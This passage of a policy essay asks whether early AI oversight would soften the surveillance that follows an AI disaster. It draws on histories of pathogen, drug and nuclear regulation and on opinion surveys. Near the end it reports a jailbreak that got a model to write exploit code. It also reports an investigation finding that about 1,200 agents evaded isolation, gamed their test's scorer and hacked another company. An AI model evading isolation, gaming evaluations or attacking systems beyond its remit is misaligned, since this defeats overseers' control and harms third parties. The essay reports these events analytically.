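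Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that in 1976 opponents in several communities were threatening to obtain local bans if federal standards did not appear soon, so the guidelines protected research as well as the public. But he believed that the scientists' original decision to proceed with caution had led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation".

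Both judgments could be correct. The outcome fits the economic theory of pre-emption, which predicts that restraint will weaken campaigns for a strict law in ordinary times. But the outcome could have been the same without the guidelines, since a strict law offered less benefit once the danger looked smaller. And because no disaster occurred, the case doesn't show how Congress would have responded to one. The evidence on AI may be less reassuring. If tests keep finding that new models are more dangerous than expected, the experts who first warned of the danger will not be lobbying lawmakers to worry less about it.

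### Pathogens before and after the anthrax letters

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris used a fake laboratory letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. Harris had some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group. He aroused suspicion by calling to complain about slow delivery. The police found the unopened vials in his car, but no law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

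*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes what followed. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the new rule. Congress ordered the rule in an April 1996 antiterrorism law that left out most of President Clinton's wiretapping proposals. From April 1997, any laboratory that shipped or received one of 42 dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Laboratories that only kept agents they already had did not need to register. Congress also told officials to keep the agents available for legitimate research.

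In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax bacteria, but the CDC knew only about laboratories that had shipped or received a select agent since 1997. Investigators considered this gap a loophole, and Congress responded with two laws:

- The Patriot Act of October 2001 set a prison term of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent in a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose did not justify. It also barred eight categories of people from handling select agents. They included anyone with a serious criminal record, users of illegal drugs, people who had ever been committed to a mental institution, and most visitors from countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism.
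- The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 made every laboratory that possessed select agents register and accept inspections. Anyone who needed access had to submit identifying information such as fingerprints, which the Attorney General used to check for criminal records and links to terrorism.

The rules became stricter again in 2012. Investigators had concluded that the spores probably came from a federal laboratory, so officials began to worry about insiders. Laboratories now had to keep assessing whether their staff were suitable to work with 13 of the most dangerous agents. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) advised staff to watch one another for signs such as aggression, depression and high stress. It also recommended cameras and biometric scanners that record each person's movements.

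These checks are still in place nearly a quarter of a century after the letters, but they cover fewer people than they once did. More than 13,000 people had approval at the end of 2012. The Federal Select Agent Program reported 8,902 active assessments in 2024 and denied access to 18 people that year.

Dias and colleagues measured the rules' effect on research in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted the papers published per million dollars of American funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the increase in funding per paper.

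| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Klebsiella (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Funding per paper also rose for Klebsiella, the unregulated bacterium, so the new laws cannot explain the whole increase. Relative to Klebsiella, funding per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The researchers acknowledged that they could not match funding to specific papers (CIDRAP, *NEWS SCAN*, 2010). Morse adds that they did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and that animal studies in high-security laboratories are expensive. Morse worked at the CDC, which enforces the rules, but the objection is reasonable.

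The field grew under the laws. The number of papers rose, and new authors and more institutions took part, although authors also left the field sooner than before. Some projects suffered badly. Wilkie reported in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* that the rules had halted a study of valley fever, a lung disease that had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules.

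This is the least encouraging of the four histories for the prevention argument. The 1997 rule controlled shipments between laboratories, so it could do little about spores from a laboratory that was entitled to have them. The rule also did not soften the response, and it may have helped to extend it, because the CDC already had a list of agents and a registration system, and the gap in that system became an argument for the next law. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators might similarly want to know who had access to a particular model. SB 53 does not require a register of who has access, and legislators could easily call that a loophole.

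Germany, by contrast, had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and it passed no new biosecurity law. Under safety laws dating back to 1900, scientists there already needed a state license to work with dangerous pathogens. Germany may have passed no new law because it had these older, stricter laws or because nobody died, and one country's experience is not enough to tell which.

### Medicines in 1938 and 1962

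The first American drug law mainly required honest labels. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the sale across state lines of drugs whose labels misdescribed their ingredients or purity, and a 1912 amendment banned false claims about what a drug could cure. Companies did not have to test a medicine before selling it.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The product, elixir sulfanilamide, killed 105 people. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* explains.

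SB 53 is closer to the 1906 law than to the 1938 one, since it mostly requires companies to describe their practices. The precedent suggests that a disclosure law may not prevent a disaster, and that the legislature will then require approval before sale. An approval requirement would burden AI companies heavily, but it wouldn't necessarily involve watching their customers. The 1938 Act dealt mainly with manufacturers, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) soon used it to require prescriptions for some drugs, so patients lost some freedom too.

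From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide as a sedative. It reached 46 countries, where many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children before its withdrawal in 1961. The FDA did not approve it at the time. According to *Thalidomide-Revisited*, the reason was reports of nerve damage in adults, unrelated to the birth defects. The 1938 law had given American reviewers the power to wait for better evidence, and the birth defects became known while they waited.

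American protection was incomplete, because companies needed only to label an unapproved drug correctly to distribute it to doctors for research. Some American patients received thalidomide this way. Still, the United States escaped most of the harm, which is the strongest evidence in the four histories that early oversight can make a disaster less likely.

It did not prevent a stricter law. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a bill to lower drug prices and increase government control of the industry, but it lacked enough support in the Senate. After thalidomide, Congress removed most of the price provisions and passed the rest in October 1962, according to *Orphans in the Market*. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over clinical trials. Kefauver's bill shows that a disaster can help an existing bill pass, though legislators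 may change it substantially first.

Americans were reacting largely to a disaster in other countries. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* describes how Taussig, an American doctor, heard about the deformed babies from a student in January 1962 and traveled to Europe to investigate. An AI catastrophe abroad could likewise lead to a crackdown in the United States, even if American oversight had worked perfectly. Modest oversight would then reduce p, the chance in the inequality of a disaster that triggers new powers, by less than it reduces the chance of a disaster at home.

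The 2026 essay *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug-testing requirements of 1938 and 1962 examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the animal tests that lawmakers demanded could have missed the danger. Even if that criticism is right, the panic was about how companies tested drugs. The rules for trials do require investigators to keep participants' medical histories for at least two years, but they also require participants' informed consent, and their purpose is to protect those participants, as *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research* explains.

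### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power already had much stricter rules than the other technologies before its disaster. Since the 1950s, the United States had required a federal license to run a commercial reactor. In 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also began stationing inspectors near some plants.

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains how this minor fault led to a partial meltdown:

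1. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the rising pressure.
2. The valve stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.
3. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. The operators relied on a different gauge, which suggested that the system was filling up, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.
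4. The core overheated and partly melted.

The accident released very little radiation. About 2 million people nearby received an average dose of around 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable health effects.

The response was nevertheless broad. The NRC tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and expanded its inspection program to place at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Companies set up their own body to police safety. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, safety standards became increasingly strict between 1979 and 1985, while officials also tried to streamline licensing. Most of these measures applied to companies. The exception was fitness-for-duty programs, which aimed to prevent alcohol and drug abuse among plant workers and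 came to include random drug tests.

Early regulation did not prevent the accident or the stricter rules that followed. But the license had required a containment building, a gas-tight shell around the reactor, which kept most of the radioactive material inside. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it includes only whether a disaster happens, not how severe it is. Oversight can also make a disaster less severe, and a disaster that kills nobody gives legislators much less reason to take emergency powers. An AI developer that detects and stops an attack halfway through might reduce H, the intrusion that follows, even though the law does not restrain the state.

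### When the response reaches people

| Technology | Early rule | Event | Response | Information collected about people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Public alarm, but no disaster | Federal bills failed; NIH loosened its rules in 1979 | Almost none |
| Pathogens | Registration of shipments, 1997 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Registration of all holders, inspections, prison terms | Fingerprints and background checks for laboratory staff |
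| Medicines | Honest labels, 1906 | Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | Proof of safety before sale, 1938 | Little |
| Medicines | Proof of safety, 1938 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad, 1957–61 | Proof of effectiveness and control of trials, 1962 | Medical records of trial participants |
| Nuclear power | Federal licenses, 1950s | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Stricter equipment, training and inspection rules | Drug and alcohol checks on plant workers |

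Stricter rules followed every disaster in the table, including the one that American regulators had mostly kept out of the country. The early rules seem to have influenced the form of the response more than its severity. Officials extended existing measures, so a partial register of laboratories became complete and a small inspection program became large. This is some comfort to supporters of modest oversight, because SB 53 applies to developers and an extended version might too.

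The anthrax letters were the only event in which someone deliberately used the technology to kill people, and they led to the most intrusive checks on individuals. This fits the earlier expectation that misuse of AI would lead to more surveillance than a model escaping its developer's control would.

Even the pathogen rules applied only to people who chose to work with select agents, an easily identified group that was never more than a tiny fraction of the population. A similar check on everyone who uses a capable chatbot would cover much of the public. The pathogen rules may therefore be a good guide to the kind of measure that would follow an AI-assisted attack, but that measure would probably affect more people.

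### The disasters that did not happen

These histories are a biased sample because disasters are easier to notice than successful precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments regulate 50 risky technologies early and leave another 50 alone. Each unregulated technology has a 20% chance of disaster, early rules cut that to 10%, and a strict law follows each disaster. On average, there will be ten disasters among the unregulated technologies and five among the regulated ones. A historian who studies only disasters will find five cases in which early rules failed and none in which they helped. The historian will miss the five disasters that early rules prevented and the five strict laws that would have followed.

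This bias makes early rules look worse at preventing disasters than they are. It is less of a problem when judging whether early rules soften the response to a disaster, since those responses are visible. Early rules have a poor record of softening them, though the sample is tiny.

The opposite mistake is to credit early rules with preventing a disaster that was never likely. The epidemics that scientists feared at Asilomar never happened, but the danger may always have been small. Yi also notes that researchers racing to clone the insulin gene broke the containment rules. Fredrickson argued in 1991 that people should judge the conference's decision only by what the scientists knew in 1975, not by the later absence of these hazards or the technology's later benefits.

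The thalidomide case avoids both problems because companies sold the drug in dozens of countries but not in the United States, so the harm elsewhere shows roughly what American reviewers prevented. AI is unlikely to allow such a clear comparison, because developers usually release a model in many countries at once, and someone could use it in a country with no AI law to attack a country that has one.

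Records of small failures can help when there is no comparison country. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases of select agents. None involved theft, and investigators confirmed only one loss, which happened during one of 3,412 transfers. These figures are reassuring but have no earlier baseline, because laboratories did not have to file such reports before the rules took effect. SB 53's incident reports could give AI regulators a record of small failures before a disaster. The individual reports are confidential, but California must start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

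## What surveys and experiments show about public demand for surveillance

Robert Higgs thought governments take new powers in a crisis partly because a frightened public wants them to act. The prevention argument depends on a similar assumption, that most people would accept or even demand surveillance after an AI disaster. Surveys taken after terrorist attacks and during Covid-19 provide a partial test.

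### Americans after September 11

In the best-known study, Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, used a national telephone survey to see which liberties Americans would give up for safety. Interviewers asked 1,448 people nine questions between November 2001 and January 2002, according to The State News' *Study* (2002). The press release, Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), put the sample at 1,488 and listed these results:

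| Measure | Majority view |
| --- | --- |
| Investigating nonviolent protesters | 92% opposed |
| Racial profiling | 82% opposed |
| Searching suspected terrorists without a warrant | 77% opposed |
| Monitoring telephone and email conversations | 66% opposed |
| Detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely | 53% opposed |
| A national identification card | 54% in favor |
| Barring teachers from criticizing antiterrorism policy in class | 60% in favor |
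| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization | 71% in favor |

The anthrax letters had only recently arrived, and about 84% of these respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack. Most respondents still rejected the measure closest to chat scanning, though a small majority accepted identity cards. If opinion after an AI disaster followed the same pattern, identity checks on AI users would win public support more easily than a duty to search their conversations.

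Davis and Silver found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, but the effect depended on trust in government. Among people with little trust, feeling threatened made almost no difference. A statistical model of the answers predicts that people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would choose the civil liberties side about 70% of the time, compared with just under 50% for people who felt threatened and always trusted it.

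This finding complicates the claim that early oversight would soften the response to a disaster. If a competent AI regulator made people trust the government more, they might accept more state surveillance after an attack. Low trust would have the opposite effect. According to the Independent Institute, Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers in 2001, but in later interviews Democrats had become less willing to limit liberties and less trusting of the government, then under a Republican president.

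The survey also tested how firmly people held their views. Among those who wanted to detain foreign terrorism suspects for as long as necessary, 42% moved toward the civil liberties side when interviewers asked them to suppose innocent people could be locked up. Among those who opposed such detention, 43% moved the other way when asked to suppose it would prevent further crimes. With opinions this changeable, the result of a poll taken after an AI disaster would depend heavily on which argument people had heard last.

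### Before and after the London bombings

The annual British Social Attitudes Survey was under way when suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system on July 7, 2005. Because the date of each interview was close to random, researchers could estimate how the attack changed attitudes by comparing people interviewed before the bombings with similar people interviewed afterwards.

*Perceptions and attitudes following a terrorist shock* (Bozzoli and Müller, 2011) used this comparison and concluded that feeling at greater personal risk made people much more willing to trade liberty for security. *Wait and see?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2021) looked more closely at the timing. It combined questions on tapping phones and email, compulsory identity cards, and bans on protest and speech into one index of support for limiting privacy and expression. A second index covered suspects'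 rights, with questions on detention without charge and torture.

| Time after the bombings | Support for limiting privacy and expression | Support for limiting suspects' rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First week | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rest of the first month | Up 19% | Up 21% |
| Second month to late November | Up 20% | Up 14% |

The percentages measure how much higher each index was than among people interviewed before the attack, not shares of the public. The rise was enough to move the average person from somewhat opposed to somewhat in favor.

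In the first week, people were already more afraid, thought another attack more likely, and gave more support to aggressive military action, but their views on civil liberties changed only later. Epifanio and colleagues concluded that the public takes its cue from elites, probably through the media, rather than spontaneously demanding repressive laws. In the first week, newspapers mostly described the attack, and they discussed counterterrorism policy more in the following weeks. A well-publicized speech on August 5, in which Tony Blair announced twelve measures, had no detectable effect.

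The evidence for this delay is weaker than it may look. The first-week comparison for the privacy index used only 237 people. The estimated rise was about 7.5%, with a margin of error that included a rise of nearly 19%. The later rise was significantly larger than the first-week one, so support grew over time, but some of the growth may have begun immediately. The evidence on newspapers shows only that coverage and opinion changed at about the same time.

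### Covid-19 and an experiment on fear

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 their agreement with statements about what they were willing to do, such as "let the government access my personal data during a crisis like the current one". A score of 6 or more counted as willing. Early in the pandemic, about 61% of Americans were willing to sacrifice their own rights, compared with more than 80% of people in China and 42% in Japan.

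The researchers described each person's choice with a simple rule. Person *i* will give up liberty *j* when

Rᵢ > cᵢⱼ

where R is the danger the person perceives and c is the level of danger at which that person would give up that particular liberty. A disaster raises R for many people at once, which pushes more of them past their thresholds. The rule also implies that willingness should fall as the danger recedes, unless living through the crisis has lowered the thresholds.

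To find out whether fear caused the willingness, Alsan and colleagues ran an experiment in six of the countries:

1. They randomly chose half of the participants to see screens that explained how quickly the virus could spread, showed overwhelmed hospitals and described how public health measures could help.
2. They asked everyone how serious a threat the virus was and whether hospitals could cope.
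3. They asked which rights people would give up, and offered a link to a contact-tracing app.

The added worry made people an estimated 16 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights and 22 points more willing to download the app. These figures estimate the effect of the worry itself, not the simple difference between the two halves of the sample. Without the screens, the average person would support tracking every citizen's phone only if it saved at least 55 of every 100 people who would otherwise die. The added worry lowered that number by about 14.

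Results from outside the experiment were similar. Fear rose with local deaths, and a one-standard-deviation increase in fear made people about 13 points more willing to relax privacy protections.

This is the strongest evidence that fear makes people accept surveillance. But the screens also explained how the government's measures worked, so some participants may have become more willing because they saw a reason for the restrictions. After an AI-assisted attack, officials would find it harder to show that reading millions of chats would prevent the next one. The questions asked about rights during a crisis, so a person could agree to all of them and still expect the powers to end.

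In the United States, Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white respondents to give up rights, and across the countries surveyed, people in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than those in the richest. The people with the most reason to fear that a government will misuse a power may therefore have the least influence over whether it adopts that power.

### How large the effects are and how fast they fade

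Single studies with dramatic results can exaggerate the usual effect. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, by Godefroidt, combined 1,733 estimates from 326 studies of more than 400,000 people. The average correlation between terrorism and support for security at the expense of civil liberties was 0.164, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. For a broader group of conservative attitudes, the correlation was 0.158 when researchers measured how threatened people felt, but only 0.072 when they measured exposure to a particular attack. The 0.158 figure may be misleadingly high, because frightened people may have favored strict security before any attack.

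Small average effects can still matter when opinion is closely divided, as it was on indefinite detention in 2001. It is less clear how well they predict reactions to an AI disaster. Most estimates concern Islamist terrorism and only 2% concern extreme-right violence, so researchers know little about how people respond to other kinds of attackers, and even less about how they would respond to an AI.

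Long-running poll questions show how quickly willingness can fall:

| Event | Question | Soon after | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oklahoma City bombing, April 1995 | Must the average person give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism? | 53% yes, April 1995 | 32% yes, March 1996 |
| September 11, 2001 | Should the government take all necessary steps, even if they violate your basic civil liberties? | 47% yes, January 2002 | 33% yes, September 2002 |

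The 1995 and 1996 figures leave out people who gave no opinion and come from different polling organizations, so some of that fall may be due to how the polls were done. Willingness to give up rights during Covid-19 also fell between March and mid-June 2020, by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation, as infections dropped. In the London data, however, support for limiting privacy had not faded when the survey ended more than four months after the bombings. According to *Are the effects of terrorism short lived* (2023), researchers know much less about how long such effects last than about whether they occur, and only the two London studies had followed them over a longer period.

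Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, months before the 2002 polls recorded falling support for such powers. Surveillance powers could therefore expand and stay in place even if the public's fear is temporary.

### Why acceptance is different from demand

Surveys usually measure acceptance of surveillance rather than demand for it. Respondents say whether they agree with a measure someone else has proposed, and agreeing requires no sacrifice from them. People who demand a measure ask for it themselves, campaign for it or vote against politicians who refuse it. Legislators can safely adopt or ignore chat scanning that the public merely accepts, but they risk losing votes if they refuse it when the public demands it.

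The London evidence suggests that public acceptance of surveillance can grow without much spontaneous demand for it. If that is typical, the severity of a crackdown depends less on public fear than on what officials propose and newspapers discuss. This agrees with Posner and Vermeule's description of officials who use a crisis to enact policies they already wanted.

Public acceptance of surveillance, or demand for it, does not determine what a government will do. Two-thirds of Americans opposed monitoring telephone and email conversations in the winter of 2001–02, when the National Security Agency had already begun to intercept some of them without warrants. The program was secret, so the public could not object to it. In Britain, Parliament rejected Blair's request for 90 days of detention without charge while support for limiting suspects' rights was still higher than before the bombings.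 Congress also left out most of the wiretapping powers that President Clinton requested after Oklahoma City, although Gallup's measure of support for more surveillance of American citizens rose from 38% in April 1995 to 47% in July 1996.

### What Americans say about AI in 2026

Polls on AI show strong support for controlling AI companies. In Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a vast majority favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks for their models. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a poll for a Harvard research center wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That figure does not show which powers voters would give the agency. It could test models, license developers or order a system to shut down, and a person might support one of these powers but oppose the others.

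Most Americans also want AI development to slow down. In five national polls from this year, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). An AP-NORC poll in October put the share at 64% (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A September poll of voters found a lower share, about half (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) preferred slowing development to stopping it.

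Several of these polls followed the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents run by major developers broke into other organizations' systems. It is unclear whether the incidents caused the high numbers, because the pollsters worded their questions differently, and that alone could easily explain a gap of 20 points. Measuring a change would require asking the same question before and after the summer.

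The incidents are also a poor guide to opinion after a misuse disaster, because the agents belonged to AI companies, not ordinary users. None of these headline results measures support for identity checks or chat scanning, either now or after a catastrophe. In the polls that Hendrix could divide by party, Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans. Because the president is a Republican, some of the people most worried about AI may be among the least willing to let the current government monitor AI users.

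### An experiment that would test the prevention argument

An experiment could measure demand for surveillance after an AI disaster and test whether an earlier law reduces it. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of five realistic news reports:

| Group | Disaster in the report | AI law already in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | A user makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help | None |
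| 3 | A user makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help | Safety plans and incident reports |
| 4 | A model escapes its developer's control | None |
| 5 | A model escapes its developer's control | Safety plans and incident reports |

All four disasters would kill the same number of people. Participants would first say in their own words what the government should do, which would measure demand before they saw any suggested measures. They would then rate specific measures, some aimed at companies and some at users, which would measure acceptance. Finally, they could message their representative. People who make that small effort probably care more than those who only answer survey questions.

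The important comparison is between groups 2 and 3. If 40% of group 2 and 34% of group 3 wanted companies to scan chats, the existing law would have softened the public's response. If group 3's figure were higher, people would be treating the disaster as proof that mild rules had failed. Each group would need about 1,600 people, or 8,000 in all, to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points. Repeating the interviews after one month and six months would show how much of the effect lasted.

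Reading about a disaster is less frightening than living through one, and a single news report leaves out the weeks of argument that seem to have mattered in London. Pollsters could partly solve this by asking the same questions about AI users every month, starting now, so that they would already have earlier measurements if a serious incident happened.

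## How governments reacted to the AI scares of 2026

Governments had to react to two AI scares in 2026. In June researchers got past the safeguards on a powerful new model, and in July AI agents hacked another company. Neither event was a catastrophe, but the responses are the first direct evidence of which powers officials use when AI frightens them. Earlier responses, such as wiretaps after September 11 and fingerprinting after the anthrax letters, are only analogies for what might follow an AI disaster.

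### A voluntary order and a private letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

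The order expressly did not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models. Its terms were milder than modest oversight because they imposed no duties on developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers could decline to take part. The order did not seek information about ordinary users, though it directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting, under existing criminal laws, people who use AI to break into computers.

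Ten days later the Commerce Department did something much more drastic. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
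| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtains a license; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| June 26 | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 only; OpenAI restricts the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
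| July 8 | The press reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the national security concern. Officials told the company orally about a possible jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

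Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that all eight could do it. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the jailbreak revealed nothing uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously, gave a different account and called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

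### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal theory, which combines four ideas:

1. An American company may need a license before it sends controlled technology to another country.
2. The department can impose that requirement on a single company through a confidential notice, known as an "is informed" letter.
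3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
4. Letting someone use an AI model over the internet releases the model's technology to that person.

Under this theory, Anthropic needed a license before a Canadian in Toronto or a Canadian employee in its American offices could use Fable 5.

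The fourth idea was new and legally doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points to three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

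The government's best defense may be that access to a model could gradually give away its technology through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the better model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

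A software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### Why compliance would have meant checking nationality

To keep Fable 5 running only for Americans, Anthropic would have had to identify them among the hundreds of millions of people who had access to the model. The company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It would also have needed to know some users' immigration status, because the export rules do not treat lawful US residents as foreign. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* noted that most states' driver's licenses do not show citizenship, and a foreign passport alone does not show whether its holder lives lawfully in the United States.

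The checks would also have spread to other businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies whose internal tools used these models to consider which of their employees and contractors were foreign nationals.

The directive did not order surveillance, but a company that wanted to obey it and stay open would have had to collect personal information on a huge scale. Anthropic avoided this by cutting everyone off. The lack of records protected users' privacy, as it did in Germany's contact-tracing app, though here users lost the service. It may also have shortened the ban, because American customers had lost access and had reason to complain. If Anthropic had already known every user's nationality, the government could have kept foreigners out for much longer with little political opposition.

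Rumors of identity checks spread quickly. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a small technology site, reported that Fable 5 had returned in mid-June with nationality controls, then withdrew the claim, which it could not substantiate. The model returned on July 1, when Anthropic made it available to users globally.

Anthropic was introducing identity checks at the time but had begun planning them earlier. In December 2025 it announced that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18, and in April it hired a company called Persona to examine identity documents and selfies. It updated its privacy policy on June 8, four days before the directive. An Anthropic engineer said the change affected only "a small subset of users" and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases" and does not list nationality among the reasons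 for closing an account.

There is therefore no good evidence that the June directive led to identity checks. But the same page says that one purpose of the checks is to comply with legal obligations, and that Anthropic may have to disclose the data in response to valid legal process. A government could later use these records under a new order, even though Anthropic did not create them for that purpose.

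Before the directive arrived, Anthropic had also started requiring 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. For many users, this precaution probably reduced privacy more than the government's order did.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, could exploit known software flaws. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts a widely used library of AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

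The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out how to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR said it knew of no important omission beyond those it had marked.

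Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked other organizations three times, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

In the June scare, officials worried about what a malicious user might do with Fable 5, so they restricted a class of users. In the July scare, no user had done anything wrong, so attention turned to how OpenAI had contained its agents. This fits the earlier expectation that fear of misuse leads to measures against people and fear of uncontrolled AI leads to measures against developers. But there is only one case of each, and other differences between the two scares could also explain the responses.

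### The federal government after July

The June order had called for the framework by August 1, so it was not a response to the Hugging Face attack. The White House said it had met the deadline, and on August 4 it reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

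The White House withheld the framework from the public even though it was not classified, according to The Next Web. The tests and the threshold for review were classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on October 13.

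Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners. During a review, the developer would limit its employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who opened it. These logs would record information about people, but probably only a small number of staff and officials.

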